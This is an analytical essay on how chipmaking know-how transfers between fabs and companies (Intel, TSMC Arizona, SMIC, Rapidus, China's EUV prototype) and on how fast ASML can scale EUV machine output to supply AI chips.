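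The engineers compared the factories at four levels: the inputs to each machine, the result of each step, the electrical behaviour of small test structures, and the finished chips. If something didn't match, they had to find the cause rather than adjust another setting to compensate. For example, if a film came out too thin, a shorter etch might hide the problem but leave the film with the wrong electrical resistance. Engineers might not discover that until they tested the finished chips.

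Under the policy, any factory could still propose improvements, but all of them had to adopt a change at about the same time. Many engineers disliked the loss of freedom. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998) defended the policy with evidence from an older Intel process, where engineers' uncontrolled changes had limited output.

Intel reported that new factories were soon matching the original factory's yield from their first test wafers. This is Intel's own account, and the company also improved other parts of its manufacturing over the same years, so Copy Exactly may not be the only cause. The policy also applies only to a process that already works, so it could not have fixed Intel's 10 nm process, because Intel had no factory with good 10 nm yields to copy.

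Intel's Copy Exactly policy shows that engineers can transfer knowledge they don't fully understand. If the length of a hose matters, they can measure it and use the same length in a second factory, even if nobody knows why it matters. Work habits are harder to record than equipment measurements, but Intel tried to copy those too. Meyer, a blogger who hated the policy, quotes an Intel plant manager who said it covered how people interact with the machines.

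A company can copy in this way only if it has full access to a working fab. A competitor could buy the same etching machine and hire someone who knows the recipe and still not know about the hose. So tacit knowledge may be a much greater obstacle to a newcomer than to an established chipmaker that wants another fab.

### Whether the know-how moved to Arizona

TSMC claims its Arizona yields are at least as good as those in Taiwan. Rick Cassidy, who ran the company's US business, told a webinar that early yields were about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese plants, Bloomberg reported in October 2024. In July 2026 Huang said the Arizona fab's yields were "as good as" those of the flagship fab in Taiwan, according to The Korea Times' *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips as it ramps up* (2026).

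TSMC gave no actual yields with these claims. A lead of 4 percentage points could easily be luck if it came from only a few lots of wafers. If yield varies between lots with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two averages of five lots each has a standard error of about 3 points. The figure is therefore better evidence that Arizona was not far behind than that it was ahead.

The result also depends on which chips TSMC compared. Apple was the fab's first customer, and its phone chips are small. If Arizona had a defect density of 0.15 per square centimetre and Taiwan 0.1, the Poisson model gives yields of 86 and 90 percent for a die of 1 square centimetre. For an AI die of 8 square centimetres, the yields would be 30 and 45 percent, ignoring any defective dies saved by spare circuits. A modest difference in defect density could therefore barely affect the yield of phone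 chips but clearly lower the yield of Nvidia's AI chips.

Apple, AMD and Nvidia can probably check TSMC's claim, because they get chips from both places, but they haven't published a comparison. Their continued orders suggest that yields are at least acceptable. The fab's NT$16 billion profit in 2025 is weaker evidence, because profit also depends on prices, subsidies and how TSMC divides costs among its subsidiaries. Overall, a large and lasting yield gap seems unlikely.

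This is strong evidence that process know-how can be moved from the place where engineers developed it. But TSMC moved experienced people, a proven process and the same types of machine together, so the case can't show how well the fab would have done without any one of them.

TSMC also waits years before moving a process to Arizona. It had made 5 nm chips in Taiwan for more than four years before mass production began in Arizona. The gap will be even longer at 3 nm, from the end of 2022 to the third quarter of 2027. After that much production, engineers have found most of the faults and written down many of the fixes, so they have less to learn on site.

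Huang said that a new process needs very close collaboration between research and production staff, so TSMC has to ramp it up in Taiwan and can consider moving it only once it is stable. That fits Hatch and Mowery's finding. But TSMC and the Taiwanese government also have political and commercial reasons to keep the newest processes at home, so the long delay in moving them doesn't prove that an earlier move would fail. The real test would be to ramp up a new process at a fab far from Taiwan at the same time as in the Taiwanese fabs.

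Moving people to a new fab leaves fewer staff at the fabs they came from. The first Arizona fab needed 1,100 people from Taiwan in 2024. If ten fabs each needed that many at the same time, TSMC would have to send 11,000, or about one in eight of its employees. The number should be much lower, because TSMC will open the fabs over many years and the later ones can take experienced staff from the first. But a company that tried to open all ten at once would first have to train most of the engineers somewhere else, which often took a year or more for the American engineers who went to Taiwan.

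## SMIC and Rapidus: how far money, hiring and licences can buy the knowledge

TSMC used its own people to move its own process to Arizona. A newcomer has to get the know-how from outside, and how it can do that depends on what protects the know-how. Patents are public, so a newcomer can read them and pay for a licence. A trade secret is usually written down somewhere, so one employee can carry it to a competitor. Experienced people also bring tacit knowledge, but it takes longer to pass on. Some know-how is built into machines and comes with them, but export controls can block the purchase whatever the buyer offers.

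Hiring brings in trade secrets and tacit knowledge together, so a company's success after hiring doesn't show which of them mattered. We can learn more by comparing companies that lack different things. SMIC, China's largest foundry, hired people who had mass-produced advanced chips, but it can't buy EUV machines. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, has EUV machines and a licence from IBM, but it had no production experience of its own.

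### How SMIC got to 7 nm

SMIC began recruiting from TSMC soon after its founding in 2000. TSMC sued in 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees and asked some of them for trade secrets. SMIC agreed to pay $175 million in 2005, and after losing a second case in 2009 it agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC shares. The hiring didn't bring SMIC close to the lead. In 2017 its best process was still 28 nm, which TSMC had introduced in 2011.

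That year SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC who had since worked at Samsung. In a letter to SMIC's board in December 2020, Liang wrote that his team of more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of process, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years, and that this would normally take more than ten. He was threatening to resign and had reason to exaggerate. But in 2022 the laboratory TechInsights found a SMIC 7 nm chip in a cryptocurrency-mining machine. The machine had been on sale since mid-2021, about three years after TSMC put its own 7 nm process into production. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC.

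This is good evidence that a company can buy know-how, though it is hard to tell what kind SMIC bought. Liang knew which approaches had worked at two other companies, and that knowledge would save many learning cycles even if he brought no secret recipes. Equipment suppliers also teach their customers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes both routes at CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, which hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron and learned parts of the process from equipment makers such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron.

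Hiring engineers costs little compared with buying machines. Huawei offered TSMC employees nearly three times their pay, according to Tom's Hardware. A thousand engineers at $300,000 each would cost $300 million a year, not much more than the $250 million price of one EUV machine.

### SMIC without EUV

Liang also wrote in 2020 that SMIC had begun work on the hardest parts of 5 nm and 3 nm and was waiting only for an EUV machine. SMIC had ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government never let ASML deliver it. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of many other machines to advanced Chinese fabs and barred Americans from supporting those fabs.

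SMIC's progress then slowed sharply. Its newest process, N+3, reached phones in late 2025, more than four years after its first 7 nm chips. Epoch AI puts N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about 20 percent higher than that of TSMC's 2018 7 nm process and half that of the version of TSMC's 3 nm process that Nvidia will use for Rubin. Press reports often call N+3 a 5 nm process. Epoch AI expects the next version to be another 20 percent denser, and doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm this decade.

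TSMC went from 7 nm to 5 nm in two years with EUV. SMIC had shown that it could develop processes quickly, so its lack of an EUV machine is the most likely reason it slowed down. The loss of American service engineers, who took tacit knowledge with them, may also have contributed. Export controls caused both, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell how much each mattered.

Without EUV, SMIC has to build its finest layers in several passes with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, as Intel did at 10 nm. By most estimates, TSMC's 5 nm process has about 14 EUV layers. If each of them took four DUV exposures instead of one EUV exposure, a wafer would need 42 more masks. At 1 to 1.5 days per mask, each wafer would take six to nine weeks longer, and so would every experiment that needs finished wafers.

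Each pass can also add defects. Suppose an extra pass causes 0.002 killing defects per square centimetre. Forty-two of them would add 0.084, enough to ruin 8 percent of otherwise good dies at 1 square centimetre, a phone chip's size, and 43 percent at 6.65 square centimetres, the size of the logic dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025.

The passes must also line up with one another. Most of the better DUV machines in China are ASML's NXT:1980i, which has an overlay error of 2.5 nm between matched machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. If two passes align separately to the layer below, each with an error of that size, the typical error between them is about 3.5 nm, or about a quarter of the 14 nm gap between the finest wires in a 5 nm process.

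China probably isn't short of DUV machines yet. The same article cites an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, that Chinese chipmakers bought 343 of ASML's immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, between 2012 and early 2026. They bought about 180 of those in 2024 and 2025. Nobody can confirm these numbers from ASML's accounts.

### Estimates of SMIC's output and yield

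SMIC doesn't publish the output or yield of its 7 nm lines, and outside estimates differ widely. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, put the whole country's output below 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. It reported a goal of 100,000 within one to two years.

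One figure measures capacity and the other output, but both can be right only if SMIC leaves more than half of its advanced capacity idle. That seems unlikely, because Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe a shortage of this capacity, and SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Probably at least one of the estimates is far off, or the two count different processes.

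The yield estimates for AI dies at 7 nm are closer together, but all are second-hand. The think tank CSIS put the yield of fully working chips at 20 percent, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Morgan Stanley expected 30 percent by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Tom's Hardware reported that only one in five of the AI chips SMIC makes for the designer Cambricon meets its target. The table uses the Poisson model to convert these yields into defect densities, assuming that the yields apply to the 910C's large dies.

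| Case | Yield at 6.65 sq cm | Implied D0 (per sq cm) | Yield at 4 sq cm | Yield at 1 sq cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, low estimate | 20% | 0.24 | 38% | 79% |
| SMIC, high estimate | 30% | 0.18 | 48% | 83% |
| A process at TSMC's usual level | 51% | 0.10 | 67% | 90% |

On these figures SMIC's defect density is about twice TSMC's, a gap no larger than those Leachman found between ordinary fabs in the 1990s. The true density could be higher if spare circuits save some dies, or lower if many of the rejected chips are too slow rather than defective. But TSMC got its 7 nm defect density below 0.1 within a year of starting production, while SMIC's 7 nm process had been in production for about four years by 2025. SMIC may have learned slowly because it processed fewer wafers, lacked good inspection machines or had fewer experienced engineers, but no public evidence shows which.

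Epoch AI reports that Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 4 square centimetres each instead of two of about 6.65, probably because of SMIC's low yield. At the low estimate of that yield, the smaller dies would almost double the area of good silicon from each wafer.

Estimates for SMIC's 5 nm process are much weaker evidence. A Korean press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki put the expected yield at about 30 percent and the expected price at 50 percent above TSMC's. Wccftech covered one social-media account's claim that the yield was 60 to 70 percent, but another account said the claim was invented. Neither report gives a die area, so the yield figures are of little use.

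SMIC can sell chips from a low-yield process because its customers can't buy them elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, export controls have given it this captive market. The controls deny SMIC machines, but they also bring in sales that fund its practice in making chips. Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI both think the main limit on Huawei's AI chips is high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rather than logic dies. Huawei filled part of the gap in logic with more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made for it in violation of the controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

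### Rapidus and the IBM licence

Eight Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022, with government support, to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido. Until then, the most advanced logic process a Japanese company had run was about 40 nm. IBM transferred the key parts of its 2 nm gate-all-around process to Rapidus, according to Jacobs in *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans while eyeing factories*.

Rapidus also bought training. It sent about 150 engineers to IBM in the United States, and by June 2025 about half of them had returned to prepare the Hokkaido plant for production, according to The Japan News' *Rapidus' 2nm Chip Mass Production 'Progressing as Expected'* (2025). About ten IBM engineers worked at the plant in early 2026. Rapidus was hiring another 30 to 40 engineers a month, mainly people who had worked in the industry in the 1980s, when Japan had half the world market, according to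 The Japan News' *Mass Production of Rapidus Advanced Semiconductors From 2027* (2025). Few of these veterans can have used EUV or made gate-all-around transistors.

Rapidus started fast, opening its pilot line in April 2025 and measuring working 2 nm transistors on 10 July. The next big test was to have SRAM working by the summer of 2026. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, Rapidus missed that date and was also struggling with contamination in its cleanroom.

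SRAM is much harder to make than single transistors. Each memory cell has six transistors, so a 256-megabit block like the one TSMC uses to test A14 has 1.6 billion in its cells alone. If one in a million failed, the block would have about 1,600 failures. Most of TSMC's A14 blocks already worked about two years before production is due, while Rapidus reportedly had no working SRAM with about a year to go. The sources didn't specify whether Rapidus's single cells failed or only its large blocks.

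In March 2025 the chairman of Rapidus was promising mass production in early 2027. By late 2026 the company was aiming for the second half of the fiscal year that ends in March 2028. On 3 December it postponed production of some chips to the following fiscal year or later, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. A spokesperson said advances in AI had made potential customers more demanding.

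Nikkei attributed the delay to technical problems, according to 聯合新聞網's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*. Rapidus will start with small quantities of a standard version for cars and robots. AI chips, which should bring most of the large orders, need an improved design kit, the files that describe to chip designers how the transistors and wires behave. Technical problems and demanding customers could both explain the delay, since customers' demands cause a delay only if the process can't yet meet them.

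Neither patents nor export controls explain these problems. Rapidus did need more money, with about ¥1.7 trillion of an estimated ¥4 trillion committed in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors*. But none of these reports attributes the missing SRAM to a lack of money.

A better explanation is that IBM could not sell Rapidus the knowledge it needed most, which was how to get a high yield from IBM's 2 nm process. IBM gave up its chip factories in 2015 and developed the process on a research line, and nobody had ever run it in volume. TSMC knows how to get a high yield from its own 2 nm process, but it keeps that knowledge secret, and many of its fixes might not suit IBM's version. Liang's team at SMIC was following a path that TSMC and Samsung had already taken, whereas Rapidus has to find out for itself much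 of what it needs to know.

The contamination could reflect missing tacit knowledge, because keeping a cleanroom clean depends heavily on habits. It could also be an ordinary problem in a new building. The delay isn't unusually long so far. Intel was about two and a half years late with 10 nm despite decades of experience, so a delay of a year or two doesn't prove that inexperience is making Rapidus fail.

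### Terafab

Tesla and SpaceX are building a fab called Terafab in Grimes County, Texas. Construction of the $16.8 billion first phase began in October 2026, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). The first buildings were going up by the end of November. The companies also started a research fab in Austin in April, but they haven't announced a working chip from it. They plan an SRAM test chip for about May or June 2027 and volume production in the third quarter of 2028, according to *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026). That would be less than two years after construction began, compared with the roughly 28 months TSMC needed in Tainan. Intel is a partner, but the companies haven't disclosed what it will contribute.

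### China's EUV prototype

China can't buy EUV machines, so it is trying to build its own. In December 2025 Reuters reported, from unnamed sources, that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers built it under false names, using parts from older ASML machines, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. One of them was reportedly Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology. A source told Reuters that the project would have been impossible without these engineers. ASML's contracts forbid former employees to share its secrets, but ASML can hardly enforce those contracts in China.

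The prototype fills most of a factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip at the time of the report. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described it that way. In October, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV machine but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

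The biggest technical gap is in the optics, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. An EUV machine guides its light with extremely smooth mirrors, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. Former ASML employees know what the mirrors must do, but not necessarily how to make them. Hiring from ASML therefore supplies only part of the knowledge, even though ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines.

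According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Epoch AI thinks a machine fit for production probably won't come until after 2030, and experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a viable one within the next decade. Two South Korean professors told Jo that Chinese announcements may be meant to weaken support for export controls or to attract funding. The Shenzhen project, however, was secret until Reuters reported on it.

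ASML delivered its first two full demonstration machines in 2006. AMD and IBM used one of them for a layer of a working test chip in early 2008, but mass production began only in 2019. At the same pace, a Chinese machine completed in early 2025 would produce a test chip by about 2027, so the official target of 2028 is believable for working chips. Mass production would begin around 2038.

ASML spent much of its time after 2008 making its EUV light source brighter, because a weak source exposes too few wafers an hour to be worth running. Its source went from about 10 watts in 2007 to 250 watts in 2018–19, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. In October 2026, the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed a separate 15-watt prototype source, which it expects to sell in three to five years.

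China should need less time than ASML did, because its engineers know which design works and have former ASML staff and real parts to study. If they made a test chip in 2028 and then took half as long as ASML to reach mass production, they would reach it in 2033 or 2034. The light source suggests that hiring can transfer a lot of difficult knowledge, but not how much of that knowledge was tacit, because the engineers could have brought trade secrets as well as skills.

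## ASML's EUV machines: how fast the supply of one critical tool can grow

ASML will probably make every new production EUV machine for at least the rest of this decade, and chipmakers that want more capacity at 5 nm or below will have to wait for one. In his March 2026 interview, Patel argued that by 2028 or 2029 ASML's output will limit AI computing more than power, data centres or packaging will. Since then, ASML has raised its production plans, and its machines are getting faster.

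### How the machine works

EUV light is hard to produce, and almost everything absorbs it, including air and glass. The machine therefore makes the light from hot tin, keeps it in a vacuum, and steers it with mirrors instead of lenses.

In the light source, a nozzle releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each thinner than a hair. A laser hits every droplet three times. The first two pulses spread the tin into the right shape, and the third turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light, but tin slowly dirties this mirror, so technicians replace it from time to time. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the source in San Diego.

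Zeiss makes the mirrors. An ordinary polished surface reflects almost no EUV light, so each main mirror has a coating of several dozen alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. A pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, half the wavelength, so the weak reflections from all the pairs add up. A coated mirror still reflects only about 70 percent of the light. If the light bounces off eleven mirrors and the mask, about 1.4 percent (0.7^12) reaches the wafer. Raising the reflectivity of each surface to 71 percent would deliver 19 percent more light, so small flaws in the coatings can noticeably reduce the light that reaches the wafer.

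The shape of each mirror must also be accurate to within a fraction of a nanometre. Zeiss measures a mirror, removes a little material where it is too high, and measures again. Patel described this work as "quite artisanal" and put the number of mirrors at about 18 per machine. At 65 machines a year, that is about 1,200 mirrors, or about 700 if the count of eleven per machine is right. Either way, Zeiss makes too few to automate the work as a maker of camera lenses would. Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it. That may be too low, since the company's semiconductor division employs several thousand, but new staff certainly need long training.

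One moving table, or stage, holds the mask and another holds the wafer. The machine prints a field of 26 by 33 mm by sweeping the two stages in opposite directions under a thin strip of light, then moves the wafer along and prints the next field. A wafer has about 100 fields, counting partial ones at the edge, so a machine that processes 230 wafers an hour has less than a sixth of a second for each field. The optics shrink the pattern fourfold, so the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer. Patel put the acceleration of both stages at nine times that of gravity, but that can be right for only one of them.

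Successive layers must line up to within about 3 nm. Errors in the stages, mirrors and measuring systems all contribute, and nine independent errors of 1 nm would use up that allowance. Each part therefore has to be accurate to less than a nanometre while moving at high speed.

### From the laboratory to the fab

Researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT reported the first EUV images in 1986. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers began paying for development at US national laboratories, and ASML joined two years later. The first demonstration machines were too dim for production, so in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML and helped fund its research. ASML bought Cymer the following year to speed up work on the light source. Volume production began in 2019.

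The decades went into inventing the machine, so they are weak evidence of how fast ASML can make more copies. Better funding probably wouldn't have sped up the invention much, because ASML's three largest customers were paying for it and still waited seven years.

### Assembly, shipping and installation

An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts and weighs 180 tons, according to finanzen.at's *ASML Can't Build Enough Machines. Is the Stock Still Worth Holding?* (2026), an investor article that gives no source for the figures. The mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. ASML assembles the machine near Eindhoven in the Netherlands, tests it, takes it apart and flies it to the customer, where ASML's engineers reassemble it and repeat the tests.

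Patel said this takes "many, many months" but gave no figure. TSMC's schedule for its second Arizona fab allows 9 to 12 months from first machines to mass production. If the company can meet it, that is a rough upper limit on the time needed to install and qualify an EUV machine. ASML can save time by moving some tests from its own factory to the customer's site, as it did during the 2021 chip shortage.

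### Patel's estimate

Patel worked out how many EUV machines it takes to supply a gigawatt of data-centre capacity a year. He counted exposures, each being one pass of one wafer through an EUV machine. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, and each goes through EUV about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million exposures. Adding the 5 nm and memory wafers brings his total to about 2 million.

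He didn't break down the rest. If each of the 6,000 wafers at 5 nm needs 14 exposures, they add 84,000. That leaves about 816,000 for the 170,000 memory wafers, or nearly five each, which is plausible for current DRAM.

At 75 wafers an hour and 90 percent uptime, one machine makes

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 = about 590,000 exposures a year

so a gigawatt takes 3.4 machines, which Patel rounded up to 3.5. He estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. He expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and just over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year.

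Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked about adding a gigawatt a week by 2030. That would take about a quarter of the 200 gigawatts, and Patel considered it feasible. But he thought Anthropic and Google would each want about as much, and Elon Musk has talked about 100 gigawatts a year in space. Together those plans come to more than 250 gigawatts a year, not counting chips for phones and laptops.

EUV machines are cheap compared with the data centres that depend on them. Patel estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $50 billion and requires 3.5 of the machines, which cost about $1.2 billion in total. ASML could double its prices and raise the cost of that capacity by only a few percent, so price does not limit how many machines are made.

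### What ASML has said since

Patel thought that ASML's suppliers could not expand quickly and that they saw no need to. ASML's plans grew faster than he expected. With its first-quarter results, the company said it would deliver at least 60 low-NA machines in 2026 and could make at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Low-NA machines are the standard kind of EUV machine, with a numerical aperture of 0.33. In July ASML (2026) raised its 2026 figure to about 65 and planned 30 percent more for 2027, or about 85. It was also looking into a further 30 percent increase for 2028, for a total of about 110. If ASML makes that many, it will reach Patel's figure for 2030 two years early.

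The increase from 2025 to 2026 was larger still. In a results interview in October, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that 65 machines would be over 50 percent more than in the previous year (*ASML Holding NV*, 2026), which implies no more than about 43 machines in 2025.

ASML could grow this quickly partly because it had prepared years earlier. In November 2022 it announced plans to expand capacity to 90 low-NA machines a year by 2025 or 2026. Orders then fell short, and it shipped about half that many a year in 2024 and 2025. The 85 machines planned for 2027 are still within the 2022 target. The 110 for 2028 would be the first test of how far ASML can exceed it.

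Fouquet told analysts in July that even 110 machines would fit into the existing cleanrooms, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the call. By Little's law, going from 65 to 110 machines a year with the same number of assembly bays means that each machine must spend 41 percent less time in its bay. If ASML can fit in a quarter more bays, the time must still fall by 26 percent. Experienced assembly teams may manage that, but ASML hasn't published its assembly times, so outsiders can't judge how hard it will be.

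By October the July plan was too small. Customers kept raising their forecasts, and ASML expected to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), but it didn't say by how much. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reported that ASML was considering adding perhaps a dozen machines to the 110 for 2028.

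ASML is also building a second large campus in Eindhoven, where construction began on 8 September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). The first phase won't be complete until 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). Machines made there would still need to be shipped and installed, so they can hardly affect the supply of chips before 2030.

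Khaleej Times reported that Fouquet denied that Zeiss or other suppliers are the limiting factor. This contradicts Patel, who considered the mirrors one of the hardest parts to scale up. Fouquet presumably knows more about this than an outside analyst, but he was also trying to reassure investors. Even if Zeiss can supply mirrors for 110 machines, it might not be able to supply them for 200.

ASML's experience with its older machines suggests that optics can become a bottleneck when the company misjudges demand. In 2025 it had Zeiss prepare for far fewer immersion DUV machines. Demand turned out higher, and shipments were low in the first half of 2026. Finance chief Roger Dassen expected ASML to catch up in the second half and ship about 130 in the year, as many as in 2025. On that forecast, the mistake delayed shipments by about six months. But Zeiss only had to get back to a rate it had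 managed before, which is easier than exceeding it.

### More wafers from each machine

Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour looks very low compared with ASML's ratings. Dassen put the current model, the NXE:3800E, at 230 wafers an hour. Its successor, the 3800F, should process 260 an hour. It will arrive in small numbers in 2027 and larger numbers from 2028. ASML has also demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source that it expects to allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031, according to MarketBeat.

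Fabs don't reach the rated speed. ASML rates its machines at an exposure dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and many layers need more to keep random failures rare. At 230 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 15.7 seconds. If 8 of those seconds are exposure and the rest is handling and alignment, doubling the dose lengthens the total to 23.7 seconds and cuts the rate to about 150 wafers an hour. Older models have weaker light sources, so a higher dose slows them even more. Machines also sit idle between lots.

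An average of 75 wafers an hour may therefore be about right for the machines in use at the start of 2026, but it is probably too low for 2030. Suppose those 275 or so machines have an average rating of 140 wafers an hour, so that 75 is 54 percent of their rating. If ASML adds another 480 machines by 2030 with an average rating of 240, the average rating of all the machines rises to about 204. At 54 percent of that, each would process an average of 110 wafers an hour. Patel said he was leaving out improvements in the machines to keep the sum simple.

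Faster models also let capacity grow more quickly than the number of machines. In July 2025, ASML expected chipmakers to add about 30 percent more EUV capacity that year than in 2024 with roughly the same number of machines, according to AllMind AI's *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

Dassen made a similar comparison for 2027, telling analysts that ASML would ship 30 percent more machines than in 2026 but add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than it did that year, according to Statementdog. ASML's own transcript of the call contains only the prepared remarks, in which "over 45 percent" is the expected growth in EUV sales in 2026. The wafer capacity claim therefore comes only from the third-party transcript, but it fits the other figures. The older 3600D, which ASML will have almost stopped selling by 2027, is rated at 160 wafers an hour. If it makes up about a third of the machines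 shipped in 2026, and nearly all of those shipped in 2027 are 3800Es, added capacity rises by 45 percent.

The 45 percent figure is the growth in what ASML ships from one year to the next, not in the world's total EUV capacity. If chipmakers have about 340 machines at the end of 2026, adding 85 raises the number by 25 percent and, with the ratings assumed above, total capacity by about 38 percent. Machines that arrive late in the year contribute little until the next.

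Chipmakers can also upgrade the machines they already have. In an interview published by ASML (2026), Dassen said that many upgrades are mainly software, so a machine is out of use only briefly and then immediately processes more wafers. If upgrades made 340 machines 10 percent faster, they would add as much capacity as 34 average machines, without any assembly, shipping or new factory space.

Demand for upgrades is strong. ASML's sales of upgrades and service rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third, and it expects €3.7 billion in the fourth. In July it forecast that these sales would grow by over 30 percent for the year, and by October it had raised the forecast to around 50 percent. But these sales include repairs and maintenance, and ASML hasn't said how many extra wafers the upgrades allow. A machine can take each upgrade only once, and a faster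 EUV machine helps only if the fab's other machines can handle the extra wafers.

### Redoing the sum

Other assumptions make Patel's estimate too high. He counted all the machines ASML will have shipped by the end of 2030, but a machine delivered that year will make few chips before 2031. Counting only those shipped by the end of 2029, about 600 on his forecast, would be more realistic. Newer chips may also need more EUV exposures. ASML says memory makers are raising the number of EUV layers in their latest processes. If AI chips move to a process with 25 exposures per logic wafer, and memory wafers need seven, a gigawatt takes about 2.65 million exposures instead of 2 million.

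The table changes one assumption at a time and then combines them.

| Assumption | New AI capacity per year |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures, without rounding | 207 GW |
| Only machines shipped by the end of 2029 | 177 GW |
| ASML's plan up to 2028, then 110 machines a year | 223 GW |
| Average of 110 wafers an hour | 304 GW |
| 2.65 million exposures per gigawatt | 156 GW |
| All four changes | 211 GW |

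The combined result is almost the same as Patel's only because the corrections happen to cancel out. If the machines averaged 150 wafers an hour instead of 110, the result would be 288 gigawatts. Their speed affects the result more than ASML's production plans do, and it is the number outsiders know least about.

All these figures assume that every EUV machine is used only for AI chips. If half the exposures go to phones, computers and other products, the 211 gigawatts falls to about 105. AI's share of capacity depends on how much buyers of AI chips are willing to pay, so a forecast shouldn't treat it as fixed.

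Gigawatts measure electricity, so a cap on gigawatts does not cap computing power. If the next generation of chips does twice as many calculations per watt, the same 200 gigawatts provide twice as much computing, even if ASML never makes an extra machine.

### Getting by with fewer exposures

Chipmakers could also make AI chips on older processes. TSMC's first 7 nm process used no EUV. If AI developers used it for their logic dies, a gigawatt of chips would need only the 816,000 EUV exposures for memory, and the same machines could support about two and a half times as many gigawatts.

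Patel thought this could happen if computing became valuable enough, but he expected a large loss of performance. Big AI models run on many chips at once, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. When each chip does less computing, more data has to move between chips. Patel said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run some large models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper, even though both use the same process node. The example therefore shows the value of better chip and network design rather than of EUV. A new chip designed for 7 nm could use some of those improvements. It would still need more power, and making it would take more immersion machines, which ASML also struggles to supply. ASML plans to raise its output of those machines by 30 percent in 2027 and may do so again in 2028.

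High-NA machines may eventually reduce the number of exposures too. They have a numerical aperture of 0.55, and ASML rates them for a pitch of about 16 nm in one exposure, compared with about 26 nm for a low-NA machine. One high-NA exposure can so replace two or more low-NA exposures on the finest layers. Intel already uses the machines for some of its 18A processors. Samsung plans to use them in volume production from 2028 and TSMC from around 2030, so high-NA machines will make little difference to the supply of AI chips this decade.

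### How firm the ceiling is

The number of EUV machines ASML can make in 2027 is close to fixed. ASML had sold nearly all of its expanded 2027 capacity by July, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, and customers who want more machines can only get them by outbidding each other. If ASML carries out its plans, the range for 2028 is also fairly narrow, from about 110 machines to a little over 120.

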